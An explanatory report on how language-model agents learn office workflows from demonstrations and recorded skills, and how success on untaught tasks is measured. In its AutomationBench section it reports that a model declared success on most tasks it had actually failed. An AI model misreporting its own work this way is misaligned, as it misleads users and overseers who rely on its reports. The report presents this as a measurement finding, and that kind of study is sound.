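# How well language-model agents handle workflows they were not shown

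## What does it mean for an agent to learn a workflow and go beyond it?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads an observation, such as a screenshot or the text of a web page, and chooses an action, such as a click or a typed command. The result becomes the next observation, and the loop continues until the task ends. People use agents for office work, web browsing and programming, and much of that work follows workflows. A workflow is the ordered set of steps, conditions and checks that people follow to do one kind of task. An agent can learn a workflow from an example instead of a full written description, and the example is far more useful if the agent can also handle tasks that differ from it.

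As a simple example, suppose a user records herself filing one expense receipt. She opens an email from a taxi firm, saves the attached receipt, enters the amount (42 dollars) in her company's expense program, and sends the claim to her manager. An agent that learns from this recording should have little trouble with the next taxi receipt. But the recording contains no example of a hotel bill in euros, or of an email with a refund and two receipts.

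### The agent loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out an early and influential version of the loop for language models. In slightly simplified notation, the agent chooses its action at step $t$ as follows:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h_t)$$

Here $x$ is the user's instruction and $h_t$ is the history, meaning all observations and actions up to and including the newest observation. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with its weights $\theta$, the numbers set by training. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same instruction can take different paths. In the expense case, $x$ might be "file this receipt" and the newest observation a screenshot of the open email. The model is then likely to click on the attachment. The click changes the screen, the new screenshot is added to the history,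 and the model draws its next action. Yao and colleagues also let the model write "thoughts" between actions. A thought changes nothing in the email program, but its text is added to the history, which later actions depend on.

A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the instruction and every observation and action in order. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or a stronger agent supplies as an example. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026), a report on an agent that operates desktop software, distinguishes two kinds of demonstration. A same-task demonstration ("self-demo" in the report) covers exactly the task that the agent then attempts, while a variant demonstration ("variant-demo") covers a related but different task.

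*UI-Mate* gives a practical reason for demonstrating a task instead of describing it. An instruction usually states the outcome, but the procedure depends on the user's own tools, folders, templates and naming conventions. Writing all of that down can take as much effort as doing the task, so users leave it out. The agent then fills in the missing details differently from run to run, and the same request can succeed on one run and fail on another.

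A demonstration fills many of those gaps, but it shows what someone did and mostly omits why. The user sent her claim to a colleague named Anna, who may be her manager or may handle all travel costs. The user left the currency field unchanged, either because dollars were correct or because she never looks at it. The trajectory fits all of these explanations, but they lead to different actions when the task changes. To learn the workflow, the agent has to work out which details were rules and which were incidental.

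One common technique is to replace specific values with variables. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) prompt a language model to extract routines from past runs, each with a short description and a series of steps. For example, a run that bought dry cat food on Amazon yields a routine for finding a product, with "{product-name}" in place of the cat food. The same technique would turn 42 dollars into "{amount}", but it would be less clear whether to replace Anna with a variable.

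A skill packages such a routine for reuse. In current products it is a file of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can load when a task seems to need it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, give a more exact definition with four parts:

- an applicability condition, which determines whether the skill suits the present situation and goal;
- a policy, which maps observations and history to actions and may consist of instructions, code or a trained model;
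- a termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, successfully or not;
- an interface, meaning a name, the inputs the skill needs and what it returns.

An agent with an expense skill needs an applicability condition to decide whether the skill covers a supplier's invoice. It also needs a termination condition to tell when to return to the larger job that the expense was part of.

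### Where an agent can keep an example

An example can influence the agent's choice of action in two ways. Training on it can change the weights $\theta$, or someone can supply extra material $m$ alongside the instruction $x$ and the history $h_t$, so that the model draws its action from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h_t, m)$. That material can be in the current prompt, in a store of past runs, or in written rules and skills. These three places and the weights differ in what they can hold.

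A model's weights are well suited to storing habits that recur across thousands of tasks, including habits that are hard to put into words, such as knowing where a save button tends to be. Habits stored this way take up no room in the prompt. But Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that developers cannot update a model's parameters quickly, so the weights are poorly suited to storing something a user explained this morning. The user also cannot open the weights and delete an outdated rule.

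An example placed in the prompt is available to the model immediately and in full detail. Yao and colleagues put human trajectories into a model's prompt without changing its weights. With only one or two examples, their agent beat systems trained on thousands of task instances or more. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 10 points higher in WebShop, a simulated online store. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the success in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples and the tested problems, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt performance. The prompt is also temporary, because it lasts only as long as the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent that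 has debugged the same kind of error a hundred times but approaches the next one as if it were new, because it lost what it had worked out in each earlier context window.

An agent, or the software around it, can save past runs and retrieve those that resemble the current task in later sessions. A run stored exactly as it happened is called a raw episode. It preserves oddities that a summary would drop, such as the day the expense program rejected a scanned receipt and the user uploaded a photo instead. But a raw episode doesn't show which details mattered, and it helps only if the search finds it. A search for "refund" may well miss a run in which the user filed an ordinary taxi receipt, even if half of its steps apply.

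Written rules and skills can include reasons, exceptions, conditions and checks that a trajectory lacks. Jiang and colleagues distinguish them from stored episodes, which record what happened rather than how to act. A person can read a skill, correct it and pass it to a colleague. But a person or model has to decide what the lesson was, and the written procedure will lack any condition that nobody thought to include. For example, the rule "send claims to Anna" looks complete but becomes wrong when Anna changes jobs.

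One recording can pass through several of these places. A screen recording starts as a raw episode, a model rewrites it as a skill, and the skill's text enters the prompt when the agent uses it. Information can be lost at each transfer. The rewriting step, in which a model turns past trajectories into general lessons, is called consolidation.

### Five degrees of novelty

Researchers can mean very different things when they say an agent generalises. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines generalisability as consistently high performance across varied instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those that differ from the data used to fine-tune the agent. The paper criticises studies for claiming it at inconsistent levels, with one using the term for picking up and placing objects in various indoor rooms and another for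 using travel, information and shopping websites. It proposes that studies state which of four levels they mean, in order of increasing difficulty: a reworded instruction, a new task in the same environment, the same task in a differently built environment (such as another airline's booking site), and a new domain.

For taught workflows, it helps to distinguish small differences from the example more finely, because much of the everyday variation is small. The expense task gives one case for each degree of difference.

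| Degree of novelty | Expense case | What the recording still supplies | What the agent must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task again | Another taxi receipt in dollars | Every step and check | Only the figure on the receipt |
| Changed values | A hotel receipt in euros | The steps and their order | Whether to convert, and what to enter in a currency field the user never touched |
| Changed or recombined steps | One email with a refund and two receipts | The single operations: save, enter, send | How often to repeat them, how to enter a refund, whether to send one claim or three |
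| New type of task, known environment | A supplier's invoice | The location of mail, files and forms | Who approves it, which checks apply, whether it belongs in the expense program at all |
| New environment | A receipt in different expense software | The purpose and the outline | Every screen, field and button |

Research tests of "the same task again" usually repeat the task more exactly than the taxi case does. The tester resets the computer to its starting state and gives the agent the demonstrated task with the same figures. Success is evidence that the agent can repeat a procedure reliably, which is useful in an office, but it doesn't show whether the agent could handle the euro receipt.

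Recombination is in the middle of the scale because the agent already has the pieces. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that learned a routine for finding a place by name on a map website. When a later task asked for a zip code, the agent followed the opening steps of that routine, added new ones, and saved the longer sequence as a separate routine. The refund email calls for something similar, but the company's refund rule may not appear on any screen, whereas the website displays the zip code.

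Because of that difference, the order of the scale is only a rough guide to difficulty. A capable agent may learn its way around unfamiliar software in a few minutes by reading the labels. But even in software it knows well, it can't discover that invoices above a certain sum need a second signature unless somebody has written the rule down or the agent asks. Tasks can also be new in two respects at once, as with a supplier's invoice in unfamiliar software. "New" here means new relative to what the user taught. The model may have encountered the same software many times in its original training data, in which case a good result owes little to the demonstration.

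### Products that turn a recording into a skill

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began selling this kind of teaching to ordinary users. Research systems based on the same idea include *Work2Skill* (2026), which builds skills from recordings of people using desktop computers.

OpenAI announced Record & Replay on June 18 in the release notes for *ChatGPT Business* (2026). The feature runs on Apple computers in the app for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and computer work. The company's launch post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, gives the example of filing an expense report. The user records themselves performing the task, and Codex then drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result.

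OpenAI makes only modest promises about how far a recorded workflow can vary. Its guide, *Record & Replay*, recommends the feature for workflows with stable steps and clear criteria for success. At replay, the user supplies "the values that are different this time", such as another file or date range. That covers another taxi receipt and, with some care, the euro receipt. Beyond that, the user must do much of the generalising. OpenAI advises her to name the inputs that might vary before she records, and afterwards to add hidden preferences such as naming conventions, field defaults and decision points. The untouched currency field is one such default. Codex treats the skill as "reusable context" and can finish the job with a browser or a connected app, so it may reach the same result without reproducing the recorded clicks. However, the guide does not promise that a skill will still work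 after a change of software.

Anthropic followed in July with recorded skills in Cowork, the part of its Claude desktop app for longer office tasks. *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) reported the launch on July 21 and suggested uses such as organising invoices in a spreadsheet or preparing a weekly sales report. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork learns new skills through screen recordings and voice-over explanations* noted that the feature resembles OpenAI's tool and said it helps when "the same task comes up again".

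Anthropic's version puts more weight on speech. According to its help page, *How to create custom skills*, a recording can last about ten minutes and captures the screen, clicks, typing and voice. Anthropic encourages users to talk as they work, because narration can explain why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. This addresses the main weakness of a bare trajectory. For example, a user processing receipts in dollars might mention that she converts foreign receipts at the rate on her card statement, which her recorded actions alone would not show. When a recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes a change to that skill instead of a new one, so a later recording of a euro receipt could extend the first skill. The user reviews each proposal before it takes effect.

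Anthropic also advises users to limit each skill to one repeatable workflow. Claude can combine several skills by itself. This is the closest either company comes to promising that an agent can recombine steps, but it applies to whole skills, not to steps within one. Claude decides whether to load a skill from a description of at most 200 characters, and it can decide wrongly on a new task. If the description mentions only taxi receipts, Claude may ignore the skill when given a hotel bill. If it mentions payments in general, Claude may load the skill for a supplier's invoice and send the invoice to the wrong person. Neither company's guide gives a success rate for skills made from a single recording, either on the recorded task or on variations of it.

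## How is success on new workflows measured?

If OpenAI or Anthropic published a success rate for recorded skills, its meaning would depend on the test tasks. An agent that learned from one taxi receipt might correctly file nearly all of the next fifty taxi receipts but mishandle most supplier invoices. Researchers call both sets held-out tasks because they were kept out of the agent's training data, demonstrations and memory. A score on held-out tasks is informative only if the tester explains how they differ from the taught ones.

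### What the tester keeps out

Testers can hold out anything from a few values to a whole software environment, and each choice roughly matches one of the degrees of novelty in the expense example.

| What the tester holds out | Degree of novelty | Expense case |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of a known task | Changed values | Teach taxi receipts, test a hotel receipt in euros |
| Types of task | Recombined steps, or a new type of task | Teach receipts, test refunds or supplier invoices |
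| Websites | New environment, familiar work | Teach one expense site, test another company's |
| Domains | New environment and new type of task | Teach expense sites, test sites for booking doctors |
| Environments | New environment, often with other actions and rules | Teach in a browser, test in a desktop accounting program |

Holding out instances is the weakest of these tests. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, contains many tasks that fill the same template with different values. On the full set, an agent that Wang and colleagues built to extract routines from its own past runs succeeded on 35.5% of tasks, against 15.0% for a comparable agent without the routines. When they kept only one task per template, the success rates were 33.2% and 20.5%. The advantage fell from 20.5 to 12.7 percentage points, which suggests that some of it came from practice on near-copies.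 Most of the advantage remained, so the routines also helped across templates.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has three test splits in a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. The cross-task split has 252 new tasks on websites that also appear in training. The cross-website split has 177 tasks on new websites from familiar domains such as travel and shopping. The cross-domain split has 912 tasks from two domains, information and service, that were left out of training entirely. The largest fine-tuned model chose the right action on 52.0% of steps in the cross-task split, 38.9% in the cross-website split and 39.6% in the cross-domain split. Accuracy was therefore 12 to 13 points lower on unfamiliar websites, whether or not their domain was also unfamiliar.

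Deng and colleagues chose the cross-task split at random, so a test task may resemble some of the training tasks. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reported substantial overlap between the two sets. To address this, it pooled the tasks, computed how similar each was to the others on the same website, and reserved the least similar for testing.

ALFWorld, the simulated household, has the same problem in its official "valid-unseen" split. Its tasks fall into six types, and the split holds out tasks within each type, so an agent can train on cleaning one object and then be tested on cleaning another. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, on successful runs of a scripted expert. The model succeeded on 94.1% of tasks in the official split, compared with 29.9% for the same model without training or examples and 89.6% for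 the expert. Together, the high score and the way the split was built are good evidence that the test mostly measures familiar skills. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues therefore made a harder split that held out whole task types.

### Success rates, gains and partial credit

Suppose a tester has $N$ tasks, runs each one $n$ times, and counts $c_i$ successes on task $i$. The success rate is the average share of successful runs:

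$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n}$$

The success rate includes whatever the agent could already do. To find out what teaching added, the tester measures the gain on a set of tasks $D$:

$$G_D = \text{SR}_D(\text{after teaching}) - \text{SR}_D(\text{before teaching})$$

It helps to compute a trained agent's gain separately for held-in environments (those used in training) and held-out ones. For example, training might raise an agent's success rate from 40% to 80% in held-in environments and from 40% to 45% in held-out ones. Gains of 40 and 5 points would mean that most of what the agent learned was specific to its training environments. Someone who saw only the final 45% could easily credit all of it to training.

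Both formulas assume that a run either succeeds or fails. With long workflows, many testers also award partial credit. If $s_i$ is the share of the available credit that the agent earns on task $i$, from 0 to 1, there are two ways to average it:

$$\text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i \qquad\qquad \text{strict} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i = 1]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s_i=1]$ is 1 if the agent earned full credit and 0 otherwise, so the strict score cannot exceed the partial one. The gap can be large. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, averages about 27 checkpoints per task. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with 95% probability, its partial score would be 95%, but it would complete only 25% of tasks. In practice, errors cluster within tasks. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8%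 and a strict score of 20.6%.

Partial credit shows researchers how far an agent got, but a partly correct result may be useless to the person who needs the task done. For example, a reimbursement claim with the right amount but the wrong approver may not get anyone reimbursed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, found that strong results on sub-tasks did not reliably lead to success on the whole task.

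Scores also depend on how the grader treats side effects. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) compares the complete state of the software before and after a run. An agent that meets eight of ten requirements but also deletes an unrelated file scores zero on that task. A grader that checked only for the requested changes would give it eight out of ten.

### Succeeding every time

A user who gives an agent the same claim to handle every week wants it to succeed every time. Pass^k measures this as the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$), about seven times the 6% chance of an agent that succeeds on 70% of runs ($0.7^8 \approx 0.06$).

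Testers don't know the true probability for each task, so they estimate pass^k from $n$ runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use this standard estimator:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs and $k=2$, it is 36/45, or 80%.

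The estimator is accurate on average over many tasks but can be misleading for one task when $k$ is close to $n$. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, where the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row are all served well. But if the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be $0.8^8$, about 17%. With ten runs, the estimate for a single task can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so a tester who wants a figure for one important workflow needs far more than ten runs.

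Raising an agent's average success rate over a whole benchmark to the power $k$ is also a wrong way to estimate pass^k. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each task of OSWorld, the older benchmark of short computer tasks. It succeeded on 57.6% of runs. Cubing that gives 19%, but the measured pass^3 was 45.4%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly always and others almost never. Over ten runs, it solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% every time. The 78% figure is called pass@k, and it measures what an agent can do with many attempts and someone to pick out the good one.

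*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises researchers for too often reporting success from a single run. Repeated runs can also show whether failures are due to chance. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gave 13 agents three attempts at each task. On the tasks labelled "divert", pass^3, the share of tasks an agent solved in all three attempts, was zero for 11 agents and 11.1% for the best, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. On another group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either all three times or never, so another attempt at a task it failed is unlikely to help.

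Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also reworded each instruction five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on simulated customer service and general assistant tasks. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many were sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little. They deliberately measured consistency separately from accuracy, by averaging $(2\hat{p}_i-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the success rate on task $i$. An agent that always fails therefore scores as high on consistency as one that always succeeds, so a buyer would need to see both measures.

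### Comparing the same agent with and without the lesson

A high score on a new workflow doesn't show that a demonstration, skill or memory helped, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. The clearest test is a paired one. The tester runs the same agent on the same tasks, once with the extra material and once without it, and keeps the starting state, the budget of steps and the grader identical. The effect is the average difference within tasks:

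$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{p}_i^{\text{ with}} - \hat{p}_i^{\text{ without}}\right)$$

Comparing each task with itself cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. The software around the model has to stay fixed too. R&D World noted that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 74.6 to 82.7 after Anthropic switched the program that connects the model to the test. If Anthropic had also added a set of skills, readers might have credited the skills with the gain.

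An average can also hide tasks on which the extra material made the agent worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts the tasks that an agent solves on every run only with the extra material ($b$) and only without it ($r$), then computes $(b-r)^2/(b+r)$. If a demonstration improves 30 tasks and harms 10, the result is 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The demonstration helps overall, but the 10 harmed tasks are worth checking before anyone uses it at work.

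Pysklo and colleagues used the paired design with software documentation as the extra material. Every run began from an identical copy of the software. Each model attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: without documentation, with the manual for the right service, and with the manuals for all four services. The last condition helps separate the effect of relevant text from the effect of a longer prompt. The right manual raised strict completion by 7.0 percentage points on average, while the partial score rose by only 2.4 points, which could have been chance. Researchers who reported only the partial score might have concluded that the manuals did not help.

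If an agent has memory, the tester also has to stop it from learning during the test. In Wang and colleagues' offline setting, the agent extracted routines from training examples beforehand, and its memory stayed fixed throughout the test. In their online setting, the agent added a routine after each test task that another model judged successful. By the fortieth task, its memory could contain routines from the previous 39, some of them from the same template, and a different order of tasks could give a different score. This is a reasonable way to measure how fast an agent learns on the job, but the later tasks are no longer fully held out. Updating memory between attempts would also distort pass^k, because on its second attempt at a task the agent could look up what it did on the first.

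### Where agents stand on workflows they were not taught

Tests without demonstrations show how much agents could still gain from being taught. *Agent-Diff* contains 224 tasks in copies of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. A task may require the agent to find two copies of a document, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. Without documentation, the nine models' scores with partial credit ranged from 38.0 to 88.1, with DeepSeek-v3.2 scoring highest. The share of tasks fully completed ranged from 29% to 76%. The tasks are fairly short, requiring at least 5.3 calls to the software on average, and the models predate the leading ones of late 2026.

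*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is a harder test based on workflows from customers of Zapier, a business automation company. In one task, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the lower-priority meeting as rescheduled and post a summary with both meetings' IDs. There is no partial credit. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of tasks. It declared success in 72% of its failures, so an agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking the final state.

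Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the model it released in November, gives these scores:

| Model | AutomationBench (strict) | OSWorld 2.1, offline set (partial) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4% | 89.3% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% | 81.5% | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5% | 87.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 79.5% | 20.8% |
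| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 83.5% | 17.9% |

The best AutomationBench score rose more than fivefold in seven months, though the leading model still fails almost half of the tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 got about twice the score of the next-best model in the table.

OSWorld scores depend on the benchmark version, the scoring method and the set of tasks. A typical OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, a much harder version of the expense claim, the agent follows a tutorial for an old reimbursement website, traces the order through email and bank records, and has to react when a new message changes the task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older short tasks but completed only 20.6% of the long ones. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported a similar strict score of 21.2%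 for its largest model, and a partial score of 53.3%. The 89.3% in the table is also a partial score, so it does not mean that Fable 5.2 finishes nine workflows in ten. It covers only the offline set, which had 82 of the 108 tasks in the August release of OSWorld 2.0, according to *RSIAgent* (2026).

AutomationBench also suggests what teaching could add. To check that the tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans wrote a hint sheet for each one, listing the right operations to call but not the values to enter. With these sheets, even small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 scored around 80% to 100%, whereas Haiku normally scored 1.5%. Most of the difficulty for such a model therefore lay in working out what the workflow required, which is the kind of information a demonstration or skill can supply. But each hint sheet covered exactly the tested task, so the result doesn't show that hints for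 one workflow would help with another.

### What can make a score misleading

The first danger is contamination, in which a model has been trained on the test tasks or close variants of them. *AssetForge* (2026), which generates training tasks for business agents, compared its training data with all 600 public AutomationBench tasks and found no exact matches or close paraphrases. Shepard and Salimans also keep more than 600 tasks private for the official ranking. These precautions guard against memorised answers, but a model may still have been trained extensively on the same software and style of task.

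*Agent-Diff* provides a rare measure of that kind of familiarity. Box added a feature called Hubs in July 2025, after the training data for most of the tested models ended. Without documentation, the models scored an average of 54.1 on tasks that used Hubs and 73.1 on other Box tasks. Giving them the relevant documentation raised their scores by 19.0 points on the Hubs tasks and 3.4 on the others. The models most likely knew the older functions already from training. A demonstration might therefore provide almost no benefit in a test on well-known software, because the agent doesn't need it, but be valuable in a company's private software.

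Writing new tasks is another defence against memorisation. In *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had agents turn existing tasks into new ones and record a checkable solution for each. Models' scores fell as the tasks evolved, but the researchers also designed the new tasks to be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the original scores came from memorisation.

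Faulty graders can make scores too low or too high. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they removed those tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all agents. The agents' confidence also matched their results more closely, because the faulty grading had made correct agents look overconfident. The audits for *OSWorld 2.0* also checked for undeserved credit. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route.

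A grader can also check for something that the instruction never mentioned. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to make the grader's criteria explicit without giving away the solution. The GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, so part of its apparent unreliability came from unclear instructions. This complicates tests of demonstrations, because a demonstration may help by teaching a procedure or by revealing which file name the grader checks for. Revealing unstated requirements is also useful in an office, where users have unstated preferences, but that help may not carry over to a task with different conventions.

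Finally, results from small or old models may not hold for the best current ones, though readers often apply them that way. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues tested only open models small enough to train repeatedly, with about four to eight billion parameters. Their evidence that ALFWorld's official split is close to its training data applies to any model, but the size of the benefit from a memory may differ between models. Even the direction of an effect can change. In *Agent-Diff*, the manual for Google Calendar raised Qwen3-VL's partial score on calendar tasks by 12.3 points and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's by 11.9.

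## Why do agents that succeed on a demonstrated workflow fail on a new one?

An agent may fail on a new workflow because the recorded demonstration lacked a rule it needed, because it made one small mistake and never recovered, because the task was longer than any it had practised, or because it kept to a routine that no longer worked. Researchers have evidence for each of these causes, but most of it comes from experiments without a recorded demonstration, so it applies only indirectly to taught workflows.

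### One demonstration fits many rules

A recording contains one value for each detail of the task, and several different rules can produce that value. The taxi receipt has at least four such details:

| What the user did | Two rules that fit | A case in which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Entered 42 dollars | Enter the total; enter the last figure on the receipt | A receipt with a loyalty balance printed below the total |
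| Left the currency field alone | Never change it; match it to the receipt | A hotel receipt in euros |
| Saved the attachment | Save the first attachment; save every receipt | An email with two receipts |
| Sent the claim to Anna | Always send to Anna; send to the user's current manager | The user moves to another team |

If each of four details has two possible rules, $2^4 = 16$ different procedures reproduce the recording exactly. With ten such details, there would be 1,024. All of them score 100% when the tester repeats the demonstrated task, so the tester cannot tell from a perfect score which procedure the agent is following.

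The agent's choice depends on what the model learned before it was given the recording, and that is often good enough. A model trained on a lot of office text will probably treat 42 dollars as the price of one ride rather than a fixed fee. That training gives it much less basis for inferring that this company sends travel claims to Anna and everything else to the finance department.

Another recording helps only if it eliminates some of the possible rules. Ten more taxi receipts in dollars would confirm that the amount varies but leave the currency rule as uncertain as before. A single hotel receipt in euros could settle it. Later processing can also lead to the wrong rule. Fine-tuning may tie a habit to the software in the training data, and a model that summarises the recording may leave out the condition behind a rule.

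*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on variety. The researchers trained small language models to find shortest paths on grid maps. They kept the number of training examples fixed and compared using many pairs of start and end points with using fewer pairs but several correct routes for each. On new maps, models trained on one route per pair succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 82% for models trained on 32 routes per pair. The pattern was the same when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 examples from one category of maths word problems. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many combinations of operations as possible, but only to 72% when the training data had fewer problems with ten solutions each. These results suggest that a user should record different cases instead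 of repeating the same one. They don't show how many recordings an office workflow needs, because the models learned from hundreds or thousands of examples.

### Small errors compound

Even an agent with the right rules has to apply them over dozens of steps. The standard theory of how errors build up comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound:

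$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over a task of $T$ steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's expected total cost. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

The bound grows with the square of the task length because one mistake can lead to more. The learner can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps. It may then reach situations that never appeared in the expert's demonstrations and, in the worst case, get every remaining step wrong, adding up to $T$ mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound on the expected number of extra mistakes is 2.5 for a 50-step task and 10 for a 100-step task, so doubling the length quadruples it. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected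 numbers would be only 0.05 and 0.1.

A modest drop in accuracy per step, such as the one Deng and colleagues measured on unfamiliar websites, can cause a large drop in completed tasks. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. At 95% per step, the chance is 8%.

This calculation assumes that the chance of an error at each step doesn't depend on what happened before, and that one error makes the whole task fail. The second assumption is false if the agent can correct its errors. If it notices and repairs half of them, the rate of lasting errors falls from 2% to 1% per step, and the chance of success rises to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance of success is 90%.

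Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that takes recovery into account:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

In this version, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. When one action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the cost can again grow with the square of the length. Both kinds of mistake can happen in filing an expense claim. The agent can correct a mistyped amount in a draft in a step or two, but it may have no way to recall a claim it sent to the wrong person.

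Ross and colleagues let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and retrain it on all the data to lower its error rate in those situations. This helped in their experiments, but *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without extra assumptions, no algorithm can avoid error that grows with the square of the number of steps in the worst case, even if it can question the expert. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) examines one such assumption, that the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions.

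A recording of a user who makes no mistakes doesn't show how to fix one. But modern language models have learned a lot about recovering from mistakes in ordinary software, including how to undo an edit or reopen a draft. The square is therefore a worst case, and real agents may do far better.

### Longer tasks can fail on familiar ground

Tong and colleagues (ICLR 2026) designed their map experiment to test new maps and longer paths separately. They trained models from scratch on random walks over all the maps, so that the models learned which points were neighbours. They then fine-tuned the models on shortest paths from one map with 2,000 points. The models succeeded on more than 90% of paths on other maps, as long as the paths were no longer than those in training. On longer paths, success fell sharply, even on the map used for fine-tuning.

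The model might fail on longer paths simply because they contain more places to go wrong. To test this, Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two parts, each with a length within the training range, and tested the model on them separately.

| | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One part solved | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both parts solved | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
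| Whole path solved, when the model could solve both parts | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The models solved the parts of longer paths almost as well as the parts of shorter ones. But even when a model could solve both parts of a path, it often failed to produce the whole path, and this became much more common as the paths grew. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability. It is different from small error rates multiplying, because the model could solve each part on its own.

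Several remedies did little. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised success rates, but they still fell as paths got longer. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best fine-tuned model. However, adding a few paths of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Adding many more paths of 22 or 24 steps helped only slightly, and adding 80-step paths made results worse.

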